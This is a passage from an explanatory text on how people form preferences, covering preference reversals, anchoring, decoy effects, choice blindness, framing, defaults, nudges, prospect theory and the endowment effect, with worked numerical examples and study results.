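- If she takes $5 over both bets, her choices are transitive, but she has overpriced the riskier bet. She asked $6 for something she would give up for $5.
- If she takes both bets over $5, she has underpriced the safer bet.
- If she takes the safer bet over $5, and $5 over the riskier bet, she has done both.

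The experiment produced the usual rate of reversals, between 40% and 50%. Only 10% of the patterns were cycles, and nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the riskier bet alone. People's choices were therefore mostly consistent with one another, and most reversals came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing. "Overpricing" describes only the direction of this mismatch and does not imply that the choice was right and the price wrong.

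Other economists defended transitivity and gave up a different axiom of expected utility. Charles Holt, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, pointed out that the usual pricing method places each bet inside a larger lottery, because the offer is random. Someone who doesn't treat compound lotteries as expected utility theory requires could therefore name a misleading price without having a reversed preference. This doesn't explain reversals that involve no chance. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but gave the later one a higher immediate cash value 75% of the time.

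### Why choosing and pricing disagree

The main explanation is that people give features different weights in different tasks. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, developed this idea into a family of models. A simple version gives each option a score:

score = k × (first feature) + (1 − k) × (second feature)

where the weight k depends on the task. Suppose an employer is comparing two typists. One scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for speed, and the other scores 6 for accuracy and 8 for speed. If accuracy gets a weight of 0.7 when the employer chooses, the accurate typist wins by 7.1 to 6.6. If it gets only 0.5 when the employer sets their pay, the fast typist wins by 7.0 to 6.5. The employer has a clear ranking in each task, but no single ranking lies behind both.

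To predict anything, the model needs a rule for how k changes. One such rule, scale compatibility, gives a feature more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. A price is an amount of money, so a person who names one can start from the prize and adjust it. Turning a probability into dollars takes more work. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people usually start from the amount to win and adjust too little. This hardly matters for a 99% chance of $4, but it leaves the price of a 33% chance of $16 much too high. In their first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the riskier bets and 7 cents below it for the safer ones.

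Their second experiment varied the sums in 49 pairs of bets. The more the riskier bet's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher, but the difference in prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when it had the smaller possible loss and 34% of the time when it had the larger one, but the difference in losses did not affect the prices. This pattern is hard to explain as a single set of values reported with error, because each difference affected only one kind of answer.

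Scale compatibility also predicts fewer reversals when the prize is not money. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky replaced cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. David Schkade and Eric Johnson recorded how long people looked at each piece of information on a screen. People who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, but the difference was small among those who did not reverse.

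Reversals remained with the non-cash prizes, so compatibility can't fully explain them. Tversky and his co-authors also proposed the prominence hypothesis, that people give the more important feature more weight when choosing than when matching. Matching means filling in a missing value so that two options are equally good, and pricing is one form of it. In one problem, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

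They argue that choosing lets people avoid a trade-off. Someone can pick the programme that saves more lives and easily defend the choice without deciding what a life is worth, but they have to decide that when they fill in a number. The same thing may happen when people compare cleaner air with a better computer. In an experiment by Julie Irwin and colleagues, 41% of people chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer.

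Preference reversals therefore favour the construction view over the simplest noise view, on which errors have no particular direction. They are less of a problem for newer noise models, in which an uncertain person's answer leans towards a default. Suppose such a person values both bets from the start of this section at their expected value, but when she names a price, she gives a weight of 0.3 to a default of half the prize. She would price the safer bet at 0.7 × 3.95 + 0.3 × 2, or about $3.37, and the riskier bet at 0.7 × 3.94 + 0.3 × 8, or about $5.16. A small liking for safety would be enough to make her choose the safer bet despite pricing the riskier one higher. Collins and James (2015) take a related middle position, that the method of asking and randomness in choice together explain reversals.

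These accounts differ on whether one of the methods comes closer to what she really wants. A defender of the noise view can say that choosing does, because it gives her no number to start from. The road safety problem makes this less convincing, since people seem to make that choice by a shortcut that ignores cost.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

If people start from whatever number is in front of them, a number that has nothing to do with a product should also affect what they will pay for it. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in a 2003 paper. They showed business students ordinary products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and said whether they would pay that many dollars for each product. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have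 to buy. Students whose digits formed a higher number offered more.

The students' prices were still consistent relative to one another. Whether their digits were low or high, they tended to offer more for the better of two wines. In another experiment, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. A sum mentioned at the start raised or lowered their demands, but they still asked for more money for longer noises. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level is arbitrary but people adjust sensibly once they have settled on it. An economist who saw only the later answers would find consistent preferences and could not tell that a different starting number would have produced different ones.

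Many people took this as strong evidence that people construct their values, but the default model predicts the same pattern. Suppose a keyboard is really worth $40 to someone and a mouse $20, but the price she offers for each is 70% of its value plus 30% of an anchor, the number she has just written down. If the anchor is 10, she offers $31 for the keyboard and $17 for the mouse. If it is 80, she offers $52 and $38. Both prices rise by $21, and the keyboard's price stays $14 higher. So her prices are coherent and partly arbitrary even though she has a settled value for each product. We could tell the two accounts apart only if the anchor determined her prices so completely that no stable value was left to explain the average, or if careful thought failed to bring her prices closer to a stable value.

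Later experiments suggest that the anchor rarely dominates people's valuations. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little or no anchoring in 2012 with common goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and got a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked a large sample whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, and found no effect on their valuations. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides pooled the experiments on buying and selling prices and found a moderate overall effect.

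The result of Ioannidis and his colleagues fits the information view well. A person who is asked whether she would pay $60 for a keyboard may reasonably suspect that $60 is a plausible price, but she has no reason to suspect this if the number is visibly random. The information view is harder to apply to the original study, since students knew where their own digits came from. Overall, anchoring supports the construction view less strongly than preference reversals do, because the effect is less reliable and settled but noisy preferences explain its most striking feature.

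### Adding an option that nobody wants

Adding an option can also change which of the existing options people choose. Suppose a shop sells one pair of headphones with a 20-hour battery for £60 and another with a 35-hour battery for £90. It then adds a third pair with a 30-hour battery for £100. Nobody should want the third pair, because the £90 pair is cheaper and lasts longer, but it does last longer than the £60 pair. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding such a decoy increases the share of people who choose the option that beats it outright, here the £90 pair. This is the attraction effect, and Hoeffler and Ariely list it among the demonstrations behind the idea that people construct their preferences.

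In random utility, the standard noise model, each option's total is a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and adding a third option doesn't change the totals for the first two. Anyone who picks the £90 pair out of three would therefore also have picked it out of two, so adding the decoy can lower the pair's share or leave it unchanged but can't raise it, whatever the values and however large the disturbances. If the share rises from 50% to 58% when the decoy is added, the customers' random error alone can't explain the increase.

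On the construction view, the decoy gives the customer a reason to choose the £90 pair. She may not be able to decide how much an extra hour of battery life is worth, but she can see that the £90 pair is better than the decoy. But settled preferences can also produce the effect if the customer's information is noisy. The economist Paulo Natenzon showed in 2019 that a customer who is still learning how much she likes each option can sensibly use easy comparisons to help with hard ones. The £90 pair's clear advantage over the decoy is some evidence that it is good.

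The attraction effect may not matter much outside the laboratory. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that they could produce it when every feature was given as a number, such as a toaster oven's scores for durability and ease of cleaning. They did not find it when people tasted a drink, or when a photograph replaced the rating of a hotel room. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only if people notice that one option beats the decoy and don't already have a strong preference between the two options other than the decoy. If they are right, the effect should be weak when features are hard to compare or people already have a favourite. Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett tested more realistic choices in 2021 and found no attraction effect. The effect is strong evidence against the standard noise model where it occurs, but it seems to occur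 mainly when people compare unfamiliar options as rows of numbers.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether people keep track of their own choices. An experimenter showed each participant photographs of two faces and asked her to point to the more attractive one. He then handed her the photograph and asked why she had picked it. On some trials, he used sleight of hand to give her the other photograph instead. Participants missed most of these swaps, and many explained the choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the face in their hand had. The researchers called this choice blindness, and others have since looked for it among people who compare AI answers.

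A participant's failure to notice the swap is weak evidence about her preferences. She may have liked one face better and forgotten which it was, or she may not have expected an experimenter to cheat. Her explanation shows that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such reasons, but it does not show that she had no preference when she pointed.

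A 2014 follow-up by Johansson, Hall and colleagues is more informative because people saw the same pairs again after the swaps and chose a second time. They had become more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected but believed they had picked. Random variation in their choices does not predict this. Someone who picks one face 75% of the time and the other 25% will repeat her first choice with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. That figure should be the same whether or not the experimenter swapped the photographs, since he did not choose which pairs to swap according to how strongly she preferred one face.

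The false feedback must therefore have changed her later choices, as we would expect if preferences are constructed. Another reading keeps more of the noise view. She may already have a taste in faces but only a rough sense of it, so she sensibly treats her past choice as evidence, not knowing that she has been misinformed about it. Even then, her next choice depends partly on what she believes she chose before, so asking her repeatedly will not average out the mistake.

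## Why equivalent wordings lead to different choices

Framing experiments keep the options and the method of asking fixed and change only the description. In the best-known one, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read about lives saved:

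- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

Another group of 155 read about deaths:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. But 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second group chose C. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and physicians. They explained it with prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks over losses than over gains. In their account, "saved" leads people to compare each outcome with 600 deaths, so they see gains, while "die" leads them to compare each outcome with no deaths, so they see losses.

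Wording also affects choices between real treatments. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offers a better chance of surviving five years, but some patients die during or soon after the operation. Tversky and Kahneman give the figures in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Some people read that 90 out of 100 patients live through surgery and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 live through radiation and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths. Among those who read about survivors, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. Physicians shifted in the same direction as patients and students. Cutting immediate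 deaths from 10 to none seems to impress people more than raising the number of survivors from 90 to 100.

### Three kinds of framing and their size

Psychologists usually follow Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth, who in 1998 divided framing into three kinds:

- Risky choice framing changes the description of a sure option and a gamble, as in the disease problem.
- Attribute framing changes the description of one feature of one thing, such as the fat in mince or the survival rate of an operation.
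- Goal framing concerns messages that urge people to do something. A leaflet might tell women that those who have breast screening are more likely to catch cancer early, or that those who skip it are less likely to.

The framing effect in the disease problem is among the most reliable in psychology. *To save or lose?* (Im and Chen, 2022) analysed 102,830 people's answers to a version of the problem and found the effect in all 49 countries examined. The average effect was a Cohen's h of 0.61, roughly the difference between 65% and 35% of people choosing the sure option. The original result comes to about 1.05 on the same scale, so the effect is smaller than that result suggested. The pandemic may have inflated even the newer estimate. The answers came from a survey about COVID-19, and *Replicating the “Asian Disease” Framing Paradigm During the 2020 COVID-19 Pandemic*, with 88,181 respondents,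 reports a larger framing effect than in normal times.

Meta-analyses give similar figures. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) pooled framing experiments and, after adjusting for missing studies, estimated the effect at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). With an effect that size, about 70% of one group would score above the other group's average. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgements, with 49,564 participants, and found an effect of 0.50 when different people saw each wording. They also found some evidence of publication bias.

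Attribute framing can have an equally strong effect. Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, asked 52 German-speaking students to decide whether a research team should get more money. When the students read that exactly 30 of the team's last 50 projects had succeeded, 92% approved the request, compared with 65% when they read that exactly 20 had failed. Each student answered both versions, with other tasks in between, so the gap can't come from differences in taste between two groups of students.

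Goal framing has by far the weakest evidence. In their meta-analyses of health messages, Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen found only tiny average differences in persuasiveness between messages about the benefits of acting and messages about the harms of not acting. The term "framing" therefore covers both this very small effect and another that researchers can reproduce very reliably.

### Does "200 people will be saved" mean exactly 200?

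David Mandel argued in 2014 that the two versions of the disease problem are not equivalent, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", just as "you need £20 to get in" means at least £20. Suppose a reader thinks that any number from 200 to 600 might be saved, and guesses the middle of the range, 400. If she reads "400 people will die" in the same way, she expects 500 deaths and only 100 survivors. The gamble saves 200 people on average under both wordings. She should therefore choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, which is what most people do.

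Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 26% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but there were only about 38 people per version, and the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in his classes for years, and 63% of his students chose the sure programme in one version and 25% in the other.

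Mandel also asked people how they had understood the numbers, and 64% said "at least". Only this group showed the usual framing effect. Claus and Walch object that he asked straight after the choice, when people might pick whichever reading justified it. In an earlier experiment by Claus, people did other tasks before answering this question. Of these people, 79% said they had read the numbers as exact, and the framing effect appeared among them too.

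Claus and Walch also compared the German equivalents of "up to 200 people will be saved" and "at most 200 people will be saved", which set the same limit. If people chose by working out the range of possible outcomes, the two phrases should affect them alike. But "up to" produced the usual pattern, while "at most" reversed it, so more people took the sure option when they read about deaths than when they read about people saved. Claus and Walch suggest that "at most 200" draws attention to the people who will not be saved.

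### Descriptions that leave out half the outcome

The original problem has another asymmetry. It describes both the good and the bad result of the gamble, but only the 200 survivors or only the 400 deaths under the sure programme. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) varied which parts of the descriptions people read. His 1,697 American participants each faced four scenarios, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

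Mentioning only one half of each option's outcomes could shift choices a long way, even without switching between "saved" and "die". In the original problem's terms, 11% of people took the gamble when the options were "200 people are saved" and "a two-thirds chance that no people are saved". When the options were "400 people are not saved" and "a one-third chance that 600 people are saved", 62% took it. With the usual descriptions, 24% gambled when they read about gains and 48% when they read about losses. When both halves of both options were spelled out, 25% and 35% did. The gap fell from 23.7 to 9.9 percentage points, so about two-fifths of the effect remained. Most earlier experiments had found that complete descriptions removed the effect altogether, but those experiments were typically small.

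| Experiment | Wording | Chose the sure option (gains) | Chose the sure option (losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Original | 72% | 22% |
| Mandel | Original | 58% | 26% |
| Mandel | With "exactly" | 59% | 43% |
| Simonsohn's classes | With "exactly" | 63% | 25% |
| Claus and Walch | With "exactly" | 52% | 35% |
| DeKay | Original | 76% | 52% |
| DeKay | Both outcomes of both options | 75% | 65% |

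In DeKay's preferred explanation, each description has a score from +1 (wholly good) to −1 (wholly bad), and people lean towards the option with the better score. "200 people are saved" scores +1 and "400 people die" scores −1. Phrases with "not" are milder, and the scores inferred from his data are −0.23 for "400 people are not saved" and +0.23 for "200 people do not die". A complete description gets the average of its two halves, about +0.39 for "saved" and "not saved" and −0.39 for "die" and "do not die", so the sure option still sounds better in the saving version. DeKay added this scoring rule after planning the study, but it also fitted the data from his earlier experiment. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes a related account by Wallin and colleagues, in which people choose the option whose words are more pleasant.

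Some framing effects occur even when all the numbers are clear. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups a choice between bets, with one person in ten playing for real money. The first group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 42% chose the $30 bet. The second group faced a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would get $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45 if it reached the second stage. Since the game reached that stage only a quarter of the time, their options were also a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. But 74% of them chose the $30. They seem to have treated it as certain, although they would usually get nothing.

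In a third problem, people made two choices at once:

- They could take $240 for certain, or a 25% chance of $1,000.
- They could lose $750 for certain, or face a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people these totals, all of them chose the better pair. Here it is easy to say which answer reflects what people want, and the noise view fits well. This is much harder in the disease problem, where neither programme is better in every case.

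### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie treat a speaker's choice of words as evidence, and call what listeners learn from it information leakage. In an experiment they published in 2006, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. The experimenter then asked for either the "half-full" cup or the "half-empty" one. Both cups now held the same amount, but people tended to treat the one that had started out full as the half-empty one. McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson had shown in 2003 that when someone calls a cup half empty, listeners guess that it used to be full.

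People therefore tend to mention whatever has increased or is higher than normal. This gives the manager in Claus and Walch's funding problem a reason to care about the wording. If she hears that 20 of a team's 50 projects failed, she may infer that other teams fail less often. If she hears that 30 succeeded, she may infer that the team's record is good. The problem does not include the usual success rate, so the wording is her only evidence of it.

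Attribute framing should therefore weaken when people know what is normal. Leong, McKenzie, Sher and Müller-Trede reported in 2017 that it did. Levin and Gaeth found in 1988 that labels such as "75% lean" and "25% fat" affected people's opinion of beef less once they had tasted it. The beef result is weaker evidence for information leakage, since a noisy decision-maker would also rely less on the label when she had better information.

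Information leakage explains less of the disease problem. A reader might take "400 people will die" as a sign that the writer dislikes the sure programme, and might reasonably give that opinion some weight. But the reader would then be using a vague hint about the writer's attitude to settle a choice for which they already have all the relevant numbers. The two-stage game is even harder to explain this way, because nothing in its description suggests that $30 is a better prize than it would be in a simple bet.

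Query theory attributes framing effects to the order in which people think of reasons. It holds that a person lists reasons for one option and then for the other, and that the earlier reasons make later ones harder to bring to mind. The frame affects which option she starts with. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) pools experiments in which researchers told people which reasons to list first. Reversing the natural order reduced the effect of the frame from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. If people were consulting a ranking they already had, the order of their reasons should not matter so much. But the result does not show why a frame brings one option to mind first, and a sensible reading of the wording may be part of the answer.

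### Defaults

A default is what people get if they do nothing. It counts as a frame here because changing it leaves the same options open. In a 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea measured the effect of a default at a large American company. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join the retirement savings plan. After that, the company enrolled them automatically unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund. By mid-1999, 86% of those hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had been there longer. Most of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the 3% rate and the low-risk fund, a combination that employees had rarely chosen for themselves.

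There are three main explanations for why people keep the default. Opting out takes effort and is easy to put off. People may also take the default as advice from an employer who presumably knows more about pensions than they do. Or they may treat the default as their reference point, so that opting out means giving up savings and opting in means giving up spending money.

Effort matters most when changing a default means filling in forms, but defaults also influence choices when changing them takes only a click. In a 2003 online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors and let them change any default with a click. The share who agreed to donate was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when people had to choose without a default. A click is too little effort to explain the 40-point gap, though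 the choice was hypothetical and people may have given it little thought.

Madrian and Shea found a sign that people treat defaults as advice. Employees hired before automatic enrolment began were not subject to it, but those who signed up for the retirement plan after it began were more likely to pick the default fund than those who had signed up earlier. They had to fill in the form anyway, so picking that fund saved them no effort. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 default studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Defaults worked better when people could see them as a recommendation or as something they already had, which supports both explanations without separating them in any one case.

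A defender of settled preferences might say that people value an option more when it is the default or has a "recommended" badge. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) work out the implications in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*. In their model, each option has a fixed value for a person, plus a fixed bonus if it has a badge. Suppose 70% of customers buy product A when nothing has a badge, and 45% do when either B or C has one.

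1. A badge on B costs A 25% of all customers, and so does a badge on C.
2. Badges on both can therefore cost A at most 50%, if the two groups of customers do not overlap.
3. At least 20% of customers should still buy A.

If A's share falls to 10%, no mixture of customers with fixed values and bonuses could have produced the data. The bonus model is therefore testable, unlike a theory that allows a new preference for every choice.

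### How large are the effects of nudges?

Defaults are the most famous kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding anything or changing prices much. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that journals are more likely to publish trials that worked. After correcting for this, they estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

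The correction depends on a statistical model of which studies go unpublished. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos could check more directly because two American "nudge units" gave them the results of all 126 of their trials, published or not. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which inflates the average more when trials are small.

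An average of 1.4 points is well above zero and may be worth having if changing a letter costs almost nothing. It is weak evidence about defaults, though, because the nudge units mostly tested letters, emails and reminders. An average over nudges as different as a reworded letter and automatic enrolment in a pension is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Some nudges may still work well even after the correction by Maier and colleagues, and selective publication does not plausibly explain a gap as large as the one Madrian and Shea found in a company's own records.

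### How much of framing each account explains

The accounts overlap, so framing effects can't be divided exactly among them, but the experiments set some limits. In DeKay's study, complete descriptions removed about three-fifths of the effect. That is a generous upper limit on the share explained by Mandel's "at least" reading, because completing a description also changes what people attend to, and the experiments with "exactly" suggest that the true share is much smaller. Information leakage is a better explanation for attribute framing, where people often lack a standard of comparison, and for defaults that come from a trusted source, but it explains little of the two-stage game.

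The non-standard preference view predicts which way choices shift in the disease problem from a single assumption about gains and losses. It does not explain the effect of the mince labels, which involve no risk. It also doesn't clearly explain why the share of people choosing the gamble ranges from 11% to 62% when every description is about saving people. One could let each phrase set its own reference point, but the theory would then need a separate rule for finding the reference point in a sentence.

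The noise view best explains the pair of bets, where everyone chose the better combination once they saw the totals. It can explain the disease problem only if the wording supplies a default answer, and it doesn't yet explain how that happens. The construction view fits the remaining findings, including the influence of the order in which people think of reasons, but partly because it rules out so few results. The strongest evidence for it comes from cases where people have all the facts, understand them, and still tend to choose the option the wording favors.

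## Whether losses weigh more than gains

Prospect theory includes loss aversion, the extra weight that people put on losses, as well as the attitudes to risk that Tversky and Kahneman used to explain the disease problem. Economists have used loss aversion to explain why investors hold on to shares that have fallen, why shares have returned so much more than bonds, and why owners ask high prices for things they would pay little to buy. Loss aversion is also the best-known case for the non-standard preference view, because a dislike of losses could be a settled part of what someone wants.

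### Prospect theory in formulas

In the version of prospect theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, an outcome x, counted from the reference point, has the value

v(x) = x^α if x is a gain or zero

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α if x is a loss

If alpha (α) is below 1, each extra pound won or lost matters less than the one before. Lambda (λ) measures loss aversion, and a value of 1 means that losses and gains have equal weight. Tversky and Kahneman's typical participant had an alpha of 0.88 and a lambda of 2.25, so winning £100 was worth 57.5 units to her and losing £100 was worth −129.5. Many models in finance still use 2.25, and one method of training language models uses a value curve of the same shape. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that 2.25 is the median for 25 graduate students who answered questions about imaginary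 gambles.

The weight that people give an outcome depends on its probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ (gamma) is 1, the weight equals the probability. The typical gamma in 1992 was 0.61 for gains, which turns a 5% chance into a weight of 13% and a 95% chance into a weight of 79%. For losses it was 0.69, which distorts probabilities a little less. A gamble that brings a gain x with probability p, and otherwise a loss y, is worth

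V = w(p) × v(x) + w(1 − p) × v(y)

where the first weight uses the gamma for gains and the second uses the gamma for losses.

Lambda affects choices only when gains and losses are mixed. When every outcome is a loss, lambda multiplies every term and cancels out. In the disease problem, with an alpha of 0.88 and probabilities taken at face value, 400 certain deaths have a value of −195λ and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of −186λ. The gamble is better whatever lambda is, so we can learn nothing about loss aversion from this problem.

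Much of the general evidence for prospect theory has the same limitation. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced 12 of the 13 contrasts the theory predicts, though the effects were often weaker. But the 1979 paper reported no experiments that supported loss aversion, according to the psychologist Eldad Yechiam, quoted in the economist Jason Collins's *Kahneman and Tversky's “debatable” loss aversion assumption*. The replication therefore supports the curved value function and the distorted probabilities, but does not settle the value of lambda. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and also found the expected curves on average. However, the estimates violated procedure invariance, which means that the shape of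 a person's curve depends partly on how a researcher measures it.

To measure loss aversion, researchers offer people mixed gambles, such as an even chance of winning £110 or losing £100. Suppose alpha is 1, the person takes probabilities at face value, and her lambda is 1.955, the average in the largest review of the evidence. The gamble is then worth

0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 1.955 × 100 = 55 − 97.75 = −42.75

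She refuses it, although it would leave her £5 better off on average. She would not accept until the prize rose above £195.50.

### Losses measured from what a person expected

These formulas leave open where the reference point is. Researchers usually set it at no change, so that any money won is a gain and any money lost is a loss. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, it is what the person recently expected, and her utility is

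u = m + μ(m − r)

where m is the value to her of what she gets and r is the value of what she expected. The function μ (mu) adds her feelings about the difference:

μ(z) = ηz if z is a gain or zero

μ(z) = ηλz if z is a loss

Here η (eta) is the weight of these feelings relative to the thing itself. Lambda means something slightly different than it does in prospect theory, because when she loses a £5 note, she loses the £5 as well as feeling the loss. With an eta of 1 and a lambda of 2, losing £5 takes 5 + 10 = 15 units from her and gaining £5 gives her 5 + 5 = 10, so the loss weighs only one and a half times as much as the gain.

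If the person does not know what she will get, she compares each possible result with each result she might have expected. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a day's work pays $4 or $12.

1. There are four equally likely combinations of expected pay and actual pay.
2. In two of them, she gets what she expected and feels neither a gain nor a loss.
3. In one, she expected $4 and gets $12, a gain of 8. In the other, she expected $12 and gets $4, a loss of 8, which counts double.
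4. Her feelings therefore average (8 − 16) / 4 = −2, and the work is worth $6 to her rather than the average pay of $8.

Someone with a lambda of 0.5 would enjoy the uncertainty. Her feelings would average (8 − 4) / 4 = +1, and the same work would be worth $9 to her. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues realised that this matters for tests of the theory, because a change in expectations should have opposite effects on loss-averse people and gain-seeking people, who weigh gains more than losses. Earlier experiments had averaged over everyone and produced conflicting results.

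*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured people's loss aversion before changing their expectations. In one experiment, 500 students said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, and others depended on a coin toss but had the same average. Students who offered to do less work under the uncertain rates counted as loss averse. The students then chose how much to work in two further situations. In both, they had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise, they would get either $20 or nothing, however much they worked. The chance of the $20 was 5% in one situation and 45% in the other.

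A student who measures gains and losses from her current wealth has no reason to work more in one situation than in the other, because her work pays the same in both. But if she has come to expect $20, ending the day with only a few dollars from transcription will feel like a loss, which she can reduce by transcribing more. Students chose to do about 26% more work when the $20 was likely. The increase tended to be larger for those who had seemed more loss averse.

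The other experiment, with 1,024 people in Bonn, used objects such as a picnic mat and a thermos. Suppose a participant has the mat and values each object at 5. If she can simply keep it or swap it, she can be sure of getting either object. In one version of the experiment, though, choosing to keep the mat carried a 50% chance of a forced swap. With a lambda of 2, not knowing which object she would end up with would lower the value of that choice from 5 to 2.5, while agreeing to swap would guarantee her the thermos. A loss-averse participant should therefore become more willing to swap, and a gain-seeking one should become keener to keep the mat. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found both reactions.

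About a quarter of the people in each experiment were gain-seeking. Under the expectations model, gain-seeking students in the transcription experiment should have worked less when the $20 was likely, but on average they worked slightly more. Expectations seem to move the reference point, but something else also affected how much people worked.

### Why owners ask so much for a mug

Loss aversion became famous partly through an experiment with coffee mugs. In 1990, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half the students in a class and let them trade with the other half. Because the mugs were given out at random, about half of the 22 should have changed hands, but the students made between one and four trades in each of four rounds. The typical owner would not sell for less than $5.25, and the typical buyer would not pay more than about $2.25 to $2.75. Economists call this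 gap between selling and buying prices the endowment effect.

The Kőszegi-Rabin formulas produce such a gap if the reference point is the status quo. Suppose someone values a mug at $5, her eta is 1 and her lambda is 2.

- If she owns the mug and sells it at a price p, she gives up 5 for the mug itself and another 10 because it is a loss. The money brings her p, and p again because it is a gain. She breaks even when 2p = 15, so she asks for $7.50.
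- If she buys the mug, it brings her 5 + 5 = 10. The payment costs her p, and another 2p because it is a loss. She breaks even when 3p = 10, so she offers $3.33.

A mug's owner asks for more than twice what she would pay for it, although her opinion of the mug never changes. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler also tested a third role, "choosers", who had no mug and said how much money they would accept instead of one. Choosers faced the same two outcomes as sellers, leaving with a mug or with cash, but either would be a gain to them.

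| Role | Prediction if paying feels like a loss | Prediction if paying feels like missing a gain | Typical price in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.12 |
| Choosers | $5.00 | $5.00 | $3.12 |
| Buyers | $3.33 | $5.00 | $2.87 |

The predictions depend on the assumed value of $5, so only the relative prices matter. Choosers gave almost the same prices as buyers, and sellers asked for more than twice as much. People seem to have minded giving up the mug but not spending the money, which fits the second set of predictions better. If reference points are expectations, a shopkeeper should not mind giving up her stock, because she expects to sell it. This would help explain why experienced traders often show a smaller gap.

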